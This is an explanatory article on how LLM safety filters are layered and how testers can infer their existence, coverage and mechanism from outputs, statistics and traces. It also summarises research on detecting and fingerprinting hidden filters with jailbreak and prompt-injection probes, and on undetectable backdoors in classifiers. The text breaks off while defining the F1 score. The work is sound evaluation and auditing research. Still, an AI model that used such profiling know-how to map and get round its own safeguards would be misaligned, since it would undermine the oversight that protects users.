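# Inferring how a language model's safety filters work from outputs and from internal records

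## The layers between a request and an answer, and what outsiders see of them

A large language model is a program that answers requests by writing text, such as a chatbot's replies. Companies that offer these models to the public usually put other software between the model and its users, and part of that software checks requests and answers for material the company does not want to serve, such as help with weapons or fraud. A *safety filter* is a part of this software, separate from the model, that determines whether to deliver, block, replace or alter a request or an answer. Much of the literature calls it a guardrail, which *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) defines as an algorithm that takes in a model's inputs and outputs and determines whether and how to act on them to reduce risk.

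Models also refuse without any filter, because developers train them to turn down certain requests. A refusal that the model itself writes because of this training is called a *trained refusal*. Commercial services usually combine trained refusals with filters. OpenAI describes its safeguards as layers: trained refusals, system-level classifiers, and offline misuse detection. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025) reports that most closed models served through an API have some built-in safety mechanism, such as input and output filters or software that rewrites the request.

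### One request, layer by layer

Suppose a bank runs a chatbot on a model rented from a cloud provider, and a customer types in a question. The bank is the *operator*, the party that builds the application.

The bank's software first adds its own instructions, which the customer normally does not see. They cover what the assistant may discuss, what tone to take, and sometimes how to word a refusal. Instructions cannot block anything, since they are only more text for the model to read, but they can change how often it refuses. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested this on 100 harmless requests. The model on its own refused 8 of them, and it refused 39 with an added instruction that primed it for refusal.

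An *input filter* then checks the request before the model writes an answer. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells one for the models it rents out through its Bedrock service. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, the filter checks the request against each of the operator's rules. If it finds a violation, the customer gets a sentence the operator wrote in advance instead of an answer from the model. On Microsoft's Azure cloud, the equivalent filter returns an error code, HTTP 400, to the operator's software, so the operator decides what the customer reads. An input filter may not check everything the model receives. AWS's filter skips the operator's instructions unless the operator marks them for checking, according to AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API*.

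If the request gets through, the answering model reads the instructions, the conversation so far and the request, then writes either an answer or a trained refusal. The wording of refusals varies. *sudoLLM* (2025) instructed models to refuse unsafe requests with one fixed message, but they still produced many variants of it. Such refusals are hard to count by machine because a search for "sorry" also catches a sympathetic reply to a medical question.

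An *output filter* checks the answer while the model is writing it or afterward. Chat services often stream their answers, showing text as the model produces it. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes an operator can choose between for this case. The filter can hold back each piece of text until it has checked it, which adds some delay. Or it can check in the background while the text is already on the screen, so the customer may read part of an unwanted answer before it is cut off. An output filter can also replace the whole answer with a prewritten message or mask parts of it, for example by putting the placeholder {NAME} where the model had written a person's name.

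A *flag* is a filter's internal judgement that content breaks a rule, and a *block* is the withholding of that content. A flag doesn't always lead to a block. Some services send a flagged request to a *fallback*, another model, usually a less capable one, that answers instead. The customer then sees an ordinary answer, which may not show that the model changed unless the service adds a notice. Operators can also set a filter to record flags without acting on them. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* recommends this "detect mode" for testing settings before they affect customers.

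A *pass* is an answer that reaches the customer with no visible intervention. Usually the filters have run and flagged nothing, but Microsoft's service also delivers answers unfiltered when the filter is down or too slow. It then includes an error message in the data sent to the operator's software. Offline detection of the kind OpenAI mentions can happen after the answer is delivered, and the customer sees no sign of it at the time.

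### One sentence, several possible sources

Suppose the customer reads "Sorry, I can't help with that request." The input filter may have blocked the request and returned the bank's prewritten message. The model may have written the sentence itself, because of its training or because the bank's instructions dictated the wording. Or the model may have written a full answer, and the output filter replaced it with this message. AWS lets operators set separate messages for blocked requests and blocked answers, and an operator can use the same wording for both.

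Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, counted the refusals produced by each layer of a small test system. Their filter, Jev, is a model that answers a question with a probability, and they placed it before and after a small open model. They used 970 benchmark requests, 720 of them labelled harmful, and worked out each result from stored answers and scores. The input filter blocked 662 requests, the model refused 15, the output filter blocked 13 answers, and 280 answers went through. A user would have seen 690 refusals that looked alike and 280 answers that looked alike, although the output filter had checked only 66 of the answers because the system skipped that check for low-scoring requests. The proportions reflect a benchmark full of harmful requests and do not apply to ordinary traffic.

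One of the harmless requests was "How do I best choke an opponent in Judo?" The version of the system with only an input filter blocked the question. In the version with both input and output filters, the question got through and the model answered it, but the output filter blocked the answer.

The share of refusals that comes from the filter rather than the model can also change greatly without showing in the usual statistics. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) kept the filter and the answering models fixed and varied only what the filter read. The filter produced 0% of all refusals in one setting, 41 to 45% in another and 99% in a third, but a results table would have described all three identically. The researchers could tell exactly which refusals came from the filter because they ran it themselves and knew its fixed refusal sentence. Outsiders lack that knowledge,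 and *Behind the Refusal* (Hackett and Garraghan, 2026) reports that researchers who test live services often struggle to tell a filter's block from a model's refusal.

### Four kinds of filter

The simplest filter is a keyword list, which flags any text that contains a listed word or pattern. Its decisions are easy to predict and it takes almost no compute to run, but it ignores context. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) gives the example "How can I not bomb the test at school?", a question about an exam that a list would flag for the word "bomb". Current products still use lists alongside newer methods. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a filter for personal data that combines probabilistic detection with text patterns that the operator supplies.

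A text classifier is a model, typically a small one, that developers train on labelled examples to score or grade text for each category of harm. Microsoft's filter grades text for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm on four levels from safe to high, and by default it withholds text graded medium or above. Such a classifier contains no list of forbidden words, so even its developers have to learn its limits by testing.

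A language model can also serve as a judge. It receives the text with a written question or policy and returns a verdict. Meta built one such judge, Llama Guard, by further training one of its own language models. Dong and colleagues point out that users can adapt it by redefining the categories. In the experiment with the judo question, Jev had to estimate whether a text provides harmful, dangerous, illegal or unethical assistance. Judges can weigh context better than a word list can, but they are slow. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (2025), by Kumar, Birur and colleagues, who work for a filter vendor, puts them at typically 5 to 10 times slower than classifiers and adds that the judges' behaviour depends heavily on how the operator words the instructions.

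An activation probe is a small classifier that works on a model's *activations*, the large sets of numbers it computes while reading and writing, rather than on the text itself. *Safe responses matter* (2026) trained one such classifier for each layer of the network, using recorded activations and labels from language models that judged whether the resulting answers were harmful. The system releases an answer if more than half of the classifiers classify it as safe.

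Since the answering model computes the activations anyway, a probe adds little computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper, found that its best probes performed about as well as full language models used as classifiers, with a fraction of the computation. It also describes a *cascade*, in which a lightweight filter checks everything and sends suspicious cases to one that needs more computation. The cascade used the language model less than 10% of the time and still missed fewer harmful cases than the language model did alone. Google DeepMind has put probes against cyber misuse into production. OpenAI added activation classifiers to its filters for GPT-5.6, and Anthropic has published a cascade with probes in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026).

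### Thresholds and errors

A filter that produces a score flags text that scores above a *threshold*. The filter will make some mistakes wherever the operator sets the threshold. It may flag harmless text (a *false positive*) or miss harmful text (a *false negative*).

The counts from Cognetti and Krishnamachari show how the two errors trade against each other. Part of their material came from XSTest, a benchmark with 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. These are the results of the input filter at two thresholds:

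| Threshold | Harmless questions blocked (false positives) | Unsafe questions let through (false negatives) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 of 250 (9.6%) | 19 of 200 (9.5%) |
| 0.9 | 1 of 250 (0.4%) | 49 of 200 (24.5%) |

The filter and its scores are the same in both rows. The judo question scored 0.88, so the filter blocks it at the lower threshold and lets it through at the higher one. The model itself refused 4 of the 19 unsafe questions that the filter let through at a threshold of 0.5, so a false negative does not always lead to an answer.

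False positives mostly affect people whose work looks like misuse. AWS's *This content has been blocked by our content filters on Amazon Bedrock* lists police analysts who review threats, health workers who process notes from crisis interventions, and moderators who read user reports.

### Three questions and three levels of evidence

Someone who asks how a service's filter works may be asking whether there is a filter at all (existence), which requests and answers it blocks (coverage), or what kind of filter it is, what it reads and where its threshold lies (mechanism).

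Whether a filter exists, what it blocks and how it works are separate questions that are often confused. If a shop's chatbot refuses every request for heavy metal songs in exactly the same words, that suggests a filter and gives a first idea of what it blocks. It doesn't show how the filter works, because a list of band names, a trained classifier or a judge with a one-line policy could all produce the same pattern. Knowing how a filter works reveals little about what it blocks, since two judges with different policies will block different things. Findings about what a filter blocks also go out of date. AWS, for example, periodically updates the models behind its filters without any action by the operator.

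The evidence comes at three levels, and an example in AWS's documentation shows one blocked request at all three. In the example, the operator has banned the topic of heavy metal, and a user asks for a playlist.

| Level | What belongs to it | The blocked playlist request |
|---|---|---|
| Output-level evidence (black-box) | Text, error codes, timing, network traffic | The reply "Sorry, I can't answer questions about heavy metal music." |
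| Disclosed signals | What a developer chooses to report: refusal codes, notices, published documents | A field in the response that gives the reason for stopping as `guardrail_intervened` |
| Internal evidence (white-box) | Activations, weights, filter scores, thresholds, code, logs | A record that the input check matched the banned topic "Heavy metal", blocked it, and took 240 milliseconds |

The last row is a *trace*, a record of which components ran on a request and the score and decision each produced. In AWS's product, the operator can turn the trace on, but the user sees only what the application passes along. AWS returns the same refusal code, `guardrail_intervened`, whether the filter masks a name in an otherwise normal answer or blocks the answer outright, and the operator can tell which happened only from the trace.

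A trace can still provide little evidence of how a filter works. The trace in the example includes the rule that matched, but no score or explanation of how the underlying model recognised the topic. Missing scores also limit outside evaluation. François and colleagues observe that interfaces such as Azure's return no probabilities to developers, so evaluators cannot compute accuracy measures that depend on them, such as average precision, which summarises a filter's performance across all possible thresholds.

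## Why a delivered answer says little about the filter

A refusal can come from several layers, and a delivered answer can also be produced in more than one way. Suppose the bank's customer asks, "How do thieves copy bank cards, and how would I notice?" and the chatbot replies with a useful paragraph about card readers and account alerts. The customer cannot tell from the paragraph which layers ran or what they decided.

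### Seven histories behind one answer

At least seven different sequences of events could have produced that reply:

1. No filter ran. The service may not have one, the operator may have turned it off, or it may have been out of order at that moment. Microsoft lets customers switch its filters off if it has approved them for this, and it does not apply its content filter to audio models such as Whisper.
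2. A filter ran and gave the text a low score. This is what people usually mean when they say that something "passed the filter".
3. A filter ran and the score fell just short of the threshold. One of Microsoft's examples is "I hate you! You are so stupid." Microsoft grades this as low-severity hate, one level below what its default setting withholds.
4. The first stage of a cascade found the text suspicious and a second stage cleared it. In the cascade in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the first stage escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system flagged 0.05% in the end. It therefore cleared about 99 of every 100 exchanges that it had escalated.
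5. The filter flagged the text, but the operator had set it only to keep a record. Microsoft's version of this setting, "annotate only", blocks nothing and returns the filter's findings to the operator's software.
6. Another model answered. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes monitors that route high-risk traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker hacking skills. Such a switch need not be secret. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, shows a notice in its app and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it.
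7. Some component altered the request or the answer and gave no notice. It might have added an instruction to keep the reply vague, or removed a paragraph. According to the website Tech Jacks Solutions, Anthropic gave up a policy of silently degrading answers to flagged requests for its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

A tester can't tell from the reply alone whether the filter tolerates questions about card fraud. It does if the question scored low. But the reply would also have arrived if the filter was down, or if the filter flagged the question and the bank only logged the flag. If the question scored just under the threshold, the filter tolerates this wording, but a slightly different question could score above the threshold.

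The bank may know little more than its customer. Microsoft's documentation shows no moderation details in the response that the operator's software receives when all the text passes. The bank would learn from an error message that the filter had failed, but it couldn't distinguish a very low score from a near miss.

### What a hundred passes change

An observation supports one explanation over another only if it is more probable under that explanation. Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, gives the size of the change. Its odds form compares two explanations, A and B, after an observation E:

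P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(E | A) / P(E | B)]

The left side is the odds of A against B after the tester has seen E. The first fraction on the right is the odds before. The second is the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of E under A divided by its probability under B. If the ratio is 1, seeing E doesn't change the odds.

The following example uses invented numbers. A tester has four explanations for how a service handles requests: a keyword list, a classifier that responds to meaning, trained refusals with no filter, and no safeguard. The tester considers them equally likely, so each starts with a probability of 0.25. The keyword list would let 99.9% of ordinary requests through, because harmless requests occasionally contain a listed word. The classifier would let 99.95% through. Under the other two explanations, every ordinary request gets an answer.

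The tester sends 100 ordinary requests and gets 100 answers. The probability of this result is 0.999 to the power of 100, or about 0.905, if there is a keyword list. It is about 0.951 with the classifier and 1 in the other two cases. To update the probability of each explanation, the tester multiplies each figure by the explanation's prior probability of 0.25 and divides by the sum of the four products. The probability of a keyword list drops only from 0.25 to 0.235, and the other three probabilities also change little.

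Now the tester sends "How can I not bomb the test at school?", the exam question that would probably trigger a keyword list, and the service refuses. The table shows how each of the two steps affects the four explanations. Its last column shows the result if the service had answered instead.

| Explanation | After 100 ordinary passes | Chance of refusing the exam question | After a refusal | After an answer instead |
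|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 0.235 | 0.95 | 0.927 | 0.015 |
| Meaning classifier | 0.247 | 0.05 | 0.051 | 0.309 |
| Trained refusals only | 0.259 | 0.02 | 0.022 | 0.335 |
| No safeguard | 0.259 | 0 | 0 | 0.341 |

One refusal raises the probability of the keyword list to about 0.93. After the ordinary requests, the odds of the keyword list over the classifier were 0.951 to 1. The refusal has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.05 = 19, so the new odds are about 18 to 1. Each ordinary pass shifts the odds toward the classifier by only about 0.05%, so the tester would need about 5,900 ordinary passes to shift them by a factor of 19.

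The last column shows that a pass can also be strong evidence. If the service had answered the exam question, the probability of the keyword-list explanation would have fallen to 0.015. The hundred earlier passes were weak evidence because all four explanations predicted them almost equally well.

A refusal can be just as uninformative. Suppose the tester had asked for help with an obvious crime, and the list, the classifier and the trained model would each refuse with a probability of 0.95. A refusal would rule out the explanation that there is no safeguard, but the other three explanations would be almost equally likely, with probabilities of 0.32, 0.33 and 0.35. To find out which safeguard a service has, a tester needs requests that the candidate safeguards would handle differently.

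The figure of 0.93 depends on the assumed probabilities. If the classifier had a 30% chance of misreading the exam question instead of 5%, the probability of the keyword list would be only 0.74. A tester rarely knows these chances for somebody else's filter. The calculation also assumes that exactly one of the four explanations is true. Real services often combine safeguards, and Bayes' rule cannot raise the probability of an explanation the tester never considered.

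The hundred requests must also be separate tests. A keyword list produces the same result every time it is applied to the same sentence, so sending one sentence a hundred times provides about as much evidence as sending it once.

### What passes do establish

A long run of passes does put an upper limit on how often a service blocks a given kind of text. If it blocks a share *p* of such requests, the chance that *n* independent requests all pass is (1 − *p*) to the power of *n*. This falls to 5% when *n* times *p* is about 3. This gives the *rule of three*, which states that after *n* passes and no blocks, the block rate is below about 3/*n* at 95% confidence.

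For 300 passes, the upper limit on the block rate is 3/300, or 1%. If the true rate were 1% or higher, a run of 300 passes would happen at most about 5% of the time. A clinic that has sent 300 typical patient notes through a service without a block therefore has good evidence that the service will rarely block such notes. The result doesn't show whether the service has a filter, because it is consistent with both no filter and a filter that blocks one note in a thousand.

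A filter can flag requests much less often than that. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a flag rate of 0.05% on live traffic. At that rate, a tester needs about 6,000 ordinary requests for a 95% chance of triggering at least one flag. With 300 requests, the chance is about 14%, so most testers would see no sign of a filter that was working normally. Even 6,000 requests are enough only if every flag leads to something the tester can see. If the operator only logs flags, no number of requests will reveal the filter.

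The limit also applies only to the kind of text the tester sent. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, the predecessor of *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Sharma and colleagues (2025) measured how often one filter wrongly flagged harmless chemistry questions from two benchmarks. It flagged 1.5% of the questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for language models, and 26.05% of those from GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. A tester who had used only the MMLU questions would have underestimated the error rate on the GPQA questions by a factor of about 17. Sharma and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the filter's limited ability, since larger versions made fewer such mistakes.

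To apply the rule of three, a tester should therefore draw the test requests at random from the requests that matter, and repeat the test after the provider updates the filter.

### The same behaviour from different programs

Even if a tester could overcome all these limits and record the service's response to every possible request, the results would show what the service blocks but not how it blocks it.

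Different programs can compute the same function. A *function*, in the mathematical sense, pairs each input with an output, and a program is a procedure for getting from the input to the output. One program can test whether a whole number is even by looking at its last digit, and another by dividing it by two and checking for a remainder. Both give the same answer for every number, so no one can tell from a list of answers, however long, which program produced it. Programs like these are called *observationally equivalent*.

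Filters that work differently can give the same verdicts. If a developer trained a classifier to copy a keyword list's decisions and it did so perfectly, the two would be indistinguishable by their verdicts. So would a third filter that stored the list's verdict for every possible message up to the maximum length, though it would be far too large to build. The responses also may not show whether a filter checks the input or the output, since both kinds can return the same message. Timing may distinguish some of these cases, but the table of requests and responses does not include it.

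Filters also reduce a lot of internal detail to very little output. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an openly available filter. Its developers used a detailed scheme of subcategories to build its training data and trace its failures, but the finished filter returns only a safe or unsafe verdict and the highest-scoring policy category. A filter with quite different subcategories could return the same results.

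Two programs with identical outputs can still respond differently to the same change. When Cognetti and Krishnamachari raised the threshold of their filter Jev from 0.5 to 0.9, it released 23 of the 24 harmless questions it had blocked. A second filter might make the same decision as Jev on every question at 0.5 but give each of those 24 a score of 0.99. Raising its threshold to 0.9 would release none of them. A tester therefore needs the scores to predict the effect of the change.

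Someone with access to the program can tell which of the equivalent programs is running, but several explanations of how a neural network reaches its outputs may still fit that program.

### Two proofs about the limits of outside testing

Many services give a reason when they refuse a request, but a single reason cannot show whether the provider is telling the truth, as Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) prove in *The Bouncer Problem*. They compare the provider to a bouncer who turns people away from a club for an illegal reason but tells them a harmless one.

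Their proof concerns a service that makes yes-or-no decisions about its users and explains each one. A user's features fall into two groups, those the provider may legitimately use and those it wants to hide. Users can only send queries, so they can check that the explanation fits their own case and agrees with the decision, but they cannot see the program. Le Merrer and Trédan also require explanations to be logical: if a reason explains one refusal, the service must refuse everyone to whom that reason applies.

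A dishonest provider can meet all these conditions. It makes the decision with its real program, which uses the hidden features, then explains a second program that it invented to reach the same decision for this user from legitimate features alone. Such a program always exists, so a single explanation cannot expose the lie. If the decision was a refusal, the simplest example is a program that refuses this exact set of legitimate features and accepts all others. Half of all possible programs that use only legitimate features would agree with the decision, since each one either accepts or refuses any given user.

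Comparing the answers to several queries can expose a false explanation. Suppose a club secretly refuses guests aged 60 or over and tells a 62-year-old that his costume is the problem. If a 49-year-old in the same costume gets in, the costume cannot have been the reason. Le Merrer and Trédan call two such cases an *incoherent pair* and prove that at least one pair exists whenever the provider uses a hidden feature. Testing every possible input would therefore find one.

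For a chatbot, this guarantee has little practical value. Even a 20-word message from a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^80 possible inputs, though most are nonsense. Targeted tests do better. Le Merrer and Trédan trained small neural networks on a dataset of 1,000 German bank customers and changed features that the bank would have to hide, such as age or sex. The decision changed in 4.25% of cases when they replaced four of these features at once, and in 0.27% when they replaced only sex and marital status, which are a single feature in the data. They estimate that a user would need 160 pairs in the first case and 2,555 in the second to be 99% confident that no incoherent pair exists. The formula behind the rule of three gives lower numbers for these average rates, about 106 and 1,700, so their estimates are somewhat cautious.

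For a filter, the proof means that a notice such as "this request breaks our rule on violence" does not establish that this rule caused the block. The real reason could be the user's country. Two users in different countries could test this by sending the same request, but they would have to suspect the country first, and a provider may use data about its users that they do not know it has. The proof does not show that any provider lies. It also does not cover evidence from outside the query interface, such as logs, an inspection of the program, or a cryptographic proof that the provider ran the program it claims. Le Merrer and Trédan suggest developing such cryptographic proofs.

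*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) addresses a different problem, that of a program that departs from its apparent behaviour in places no tester can find. A *backdoor* is a hidden mechanism that lets the holder of a secret key change a classifier's decision by slightly changing the input. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications, and the company could then sell applicants small changes to their profiles that guarantee approval.

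The first version of the result works for any classifier. It uses a *digital signature*, a piece of data that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message but that anyone can check with a public key. The company adds a signature checker to the classifier. If part of the input is a valid signature for the rest, the checker sets the decision. Otherwise, the classifier works as before. Without the secret key, no efficient algorithm can find an input on which the altered classifier and the original differ. The proof assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Cryptographers generally accept this assumption, but nobody has proved it.

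This version hides the backdoor only from testers who send inputs. Someone who reads the program could notice the signature checker, even without being able to trigger the backdoor.

In the second version, the backdoor stays hidden even from an inspector who has all the weights and the training data. The company follows the agreed training method and tampers only with the random numbers that go into it. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for two simple kinds of network, each with a single hidden layer of randomly chosen features. The proofs rest on stronger assumptions, namely that no efficient algorithm can solve certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) and about finding faint patterns in random data.

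The second version does not cover today's language models or the filters developers make from them, which have many layers, all adjusted by training. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. The second version also does not cover every way of planting a backdoor. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that if a backdoor enters only through the labels of manipulated training data, a defender with the full model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can reconstruct the backdoor's trigger rule.

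A backdoor that can't be detected may still be removable. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a defence that adds random noise to an input several times and averages the results. This cancels the effect of small changes to the input, but the defender has to know roughly how large those changes can be. The proofs limit what a clean test record can rule out when the tester does not trust the party that built the filter. They are not evidence that any deployed filter contains a backdoor.

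### When behaviour is enough

People outside the company deal only with what a service does, and for many decisions they don't need to know how its filter works. For example, a clinic choosing between two services can send both the same sample of its own notes and pick the one with fewer wrongful blocks, without knowing whether either service uses a list or a classifier.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors of AI systems should at minimum be able to send queries of their choice and see the responses. This access does not expose trade secrets, and auditors can use the same test on very different systems or repeat it after the developer changes the software. The responses are also clearly the system's own behaviour, whereas the effects of training data or code are open to argument.

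Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical test of a presumption, similar to a presumption in law. The choice of presumption can decide the result. Suppose a service may block at most 1% of harmless medical questions, and an auditor has seen 100 pass without a block. If the law presumes that the service complies, nothing in this record counts against it. If the service has to prove its compliance, it would need about 300 passes without a block, because a service that blocks 1% of these questions would still pass 100 in a row about 37% of the time.

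Cen and Alur also point out that the queries in such audits cannot reveal what the developer intended or whether it followed good practice, and may not provide the evidence that a court needs. Three kinds of decision often require more than evidence of behaviour.

Knowing how a filter works can help predict what the service will do with new kinds of input. A record of past behaviour covers only the requests in the sample and similar ones, and the two sets of chemistry questions show how close that similarity may need to be. Someone who knows that a service uses a keyword list, and has the list, can predict its verdict on any sentence. Knowing that it uses a trained classifier helps much less, so testing the new kind of text may be more useful than having a description of the mechanism.

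If a bank's chatbot wrongly refuses a customer, the refusal alone does not show whether the bank, the cloud provider or the model's developer is at fault. Similarly, a good answer may not show which model produced it. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes tests of Claude Fable 5 run through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. When a filter flagged a task, the older model Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to avoid crediting Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work.

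Fixing a fault also requires knowing which layer caused it. If an input filter's score makes a service refuse the judo question, the operator can raise the filter's threshold. If the refusal comes from the bank's instructions, the bank has to reword them, and if it comes from the model's training, the developer may have to train the model further. An operator could try each remedy in turn, but only for the layers it controls.

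Even when engineers know which component is faulty, its behaviour may not show whether a repair will work. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can convert a neural network into another of similar size that gives the same output for every input but does not change under gradient descent, the standard method of training. An engineer who wanted to train a filter to stop blocking judo questions might succeed with the original but would fail with the converted copy. The engineer could not have determined from outputs before the repair which of the two it was.

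## Controlled experiments that tell a filter's block from a model's refusal

A tester who probes somebody else's chatbot can guess which layer refused a request but usually can't check the guess. Researchers avoid this problem by connecting a filter of their choice to a model, then testing whether a method that uses only outward behaviour can recover what they built. This shows how often the method is right, at least for systems like those they built.

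The operator of a system can count its filter's blocks exactly. Zhang and colleagues did this by searching for their filter's fixed message. They warn against searching for similar wording instead, because that would count some of the model's own refusals as blocks.

In one comparison of two systems built on the same model, the first refused all 100 harmful requests and the second refused 91, so they looked similar from outside. The filter produced 99 of the refusals in the first system but none in the second system, where it could not read the format of the requests.

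### Forty prompts and three kinds of signal

Hackett and Garraghan tested whether an outsider can detect a filter without knowing anything about the system. They combined nine filters, six styles of block message and three commercial models (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) to make 162 systems, and also ran controls with no added filter. The message style matters because a block that arrives with an error code and an explanation is much easier to recognise than one that looks just like a trained refusal.

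The method sends 40 prompts to each system. Ten are harmless and show how the system normally behaves. The other 30 are split equally among three kinds of content that filters commonly screen for: prompt injection (text meant to override the operator's instructions), jailbreaks (requests written to get around a model's training) and toxic language. Hackett and Garraghan chose these 30 to trigger a filter without making the model itself refuse, because the two layers can be distinguished only with prompts that they treat differently.

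The method then compares three kinds of signal between the harmless and the triggering prompts:

- HTTP signals are the technical data that accompany a reply on the web. They include a status code (200 means success), headers, and the structure of the reply.
- Wording signals are phrases that announce a block, and sentences that recur in exactly the same form.
- Timing signals are the total response time and an estimate of the time per token, the word or piece of a word that a model writes in one step.

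Some of these signals are measurements, such as response time, and others are categories, such as whether a reply contains a certain sentence. For measurements, Hackett and Garraghan use the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which finds the point where two sets of values differ most. Suppose 8 of 10 replies to triggering prompts arrive within one second, but only 1 of 10 replies to harmless prompts does. The gap at one second is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. If no other point shows a larger gap, the test gives a *p-value* of about 0.012, which is the probability of a gap at least that large if the kind of prompt made no difference to the timing.

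### Fisher's test by hand

For categories, the method uses Fisher's exact test, which can be worked out by counting. Suppose a canned message appears in none of the replies to 10 harmless prompts and in all of the replies to 10 triggering prompts. If the kind of prompt made no difference, every way of distributing the 10 canned messages among the 20 replies would be equally likely. There are 184,756 ways to do this, and only one puts every canned message on a triggering prompt. The test also counts the opposite result, with every message on a harmless prompt, because it would be just as extreme. The p-value is therefore 2 / 184,756, or about 0.00001.

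Suppose the message appears after only 3 of the 10 triggering prompts and none of the harmless ones. There are 1,140 ways to choose 3 replies out of 20. In 120 of them, all three replies belong to triggering prompts, and in another 120, all three belong to harmless prompts. The p-value is therefore 240 / 1,140, or about 0.21. A difference this large would occur by chance in about one test out of five, so a tester could not conclude much from it.

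| Canned messages after 10 triggering prompts (none after 10 harmless ones) | Ways to place them among 20 replies | Ways that put all of them on triggering prompts | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,140 | 120 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 4,845 | 210 | 0.087 |
| 5 | 15,504 | 252 | 0.033 |
| 8 | 125,970 | 45 | 0.0007 |
| 10 | 184,756 | 1 | 0.00001 |

A tester with ten prompts of each kind needs at least five canned messages to reach the common significance threshold of 0.05. A filter that blocks 30% of the triggering prompts would produce five or more only about 15% of the time, so a test of this size would usually miss it. Using more prompts solves the problem. If the message appears after 12 of 40 triggering prompts and none of 40 harmless ones, the block rate is still 30%, but the p-value is about 0.0002.

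A tester who compares many signals will also find some differences by chance. Statisticians correct for this by raising the p-values according to the number of comparisons, and they often write the corrected value as *q*. Hackett and Garraghan report q below 0.001 for the difference between harmless and malicious prompts. With ten prompts of each kind, a yes-or-no signal can have an uncorrected p-value below 0.001 only if it appears after at least eight of the malicious prompts. The filters in this experiment therefore produced a clear signal after most of the malicious prompts or changed several signals at once, which is expected because the researchers chose those prompts to trigger the filters.

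Fisher's test shows that the message depends on the kind of prompt, but not which layer produced it. If the bank's instructions tell the model to refuse with one fixed sentence, and it does so for all ten triggering prompts, the p-value is again 0.00001. The difference in replies therefore implies a filter only if the model on its own would have answered the triggering prompts.

### How well the method worked

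Hackett and Garraghan report that their method detected the filter in every system and raised no false alarms in the controls. HTTP signals alone revealed the filter in 67% of the systems, because some styles of block leave the HTTP data unchanged. If two of the six styles do this, HTTP signals would reveal the filter in 108 of 162 systems, which matches the 67% figure.

The perfect score covers only nine different filters, each used in 18 of the 162 systems. If the nine were a random sample of the filters in use, the method could still miss up to 28% of filters, at 95% confidence. But the 162 systems are good evidence that the method works across different models and styles of message.

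Hackett and Garraghan compared the method with a language model that read the replies and judged whether a filter was present. The judge detected 86% of the filters but also reported one in 33% of the unfiltered controls. Their summary of the study does not give the number of controls. There may have been three, one for each model, since a single false alarm would then make 33%. In that case, the judge's true false-alarm rate could be anywhere between about 1% and 91%. The new method's lack of false alarms would be equally weak evidence, because a method with a true false-alarm rate of 63% would still raise none in three controls about 5% of the time.

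Timing was less reliable than HTTP data and wording. An input filter can reply quickly because it can return its message before the model writes anything. A model without a filter can also reply quickly to a malicious prompt, because it sometimes writes a shorter reply, which takes less time. Suppose a model needs half a second to start and then writes 100 tokens per second. A 400-token answer takes 4.5 seconds, and a 20-token refusal takes 0.7 seconds. The total response times differ greatly even though there is no filter.

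Dividing the time by the number of tokens doesn't fully correct for this. In the example, the long answer takes about 0.011 seconds per token and the short refusal 0.035, because the refusal spreads the half second at the start over fewer tokens. But if an output filter waits for the complete answer and then replaces it, the user receives a short message after a long delay. Hackett and Garraghan therefore treat timing as supporting evidence and also check whether each signal changed in the direction a block would cause.

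The method can also show roughly what a filter covers, since the tester can see which of the three sets of prompts changed the replies. The results broadly matched the vendors' claims. The one surprise was that a filter its vendor describes as a prompt injection detector reacted weakly to jailbreaks, even though jailbreaks and prompt injections overlap.

Hackett and Garraghan list both Lancaster University and Mindgard as affiliations. Mindgard sells security testing for AI systems and names Garraghan as its founder (Mindgard, 2026). A finding that outsiders can profile hidden filters supports the case for buying such tests. This commercial interest makes replication by researchers who don't share it more valuable, though it is no reason to reject the measurements.

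### Attributing a single refusal

Even when a service is known to have a filter, a particular refusal may have come from the model. To tell the two apart, Hackett and Garraghan record the combination of signals that accompanies a system's blocks, such as a status code, a header and a recurring phrase, which they call a fingerprint. The fingerprint correctly captured all six styles of block, and they then used it to sort the replies to 100 prompts they hadn't used to make it.

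They measure the result with the *F1 score*, which combines two rates. *Precision* is the share of the replies labelled as blocks that really are blocks. *Recall* is the share of the real blocks that the method finds. The formula is:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

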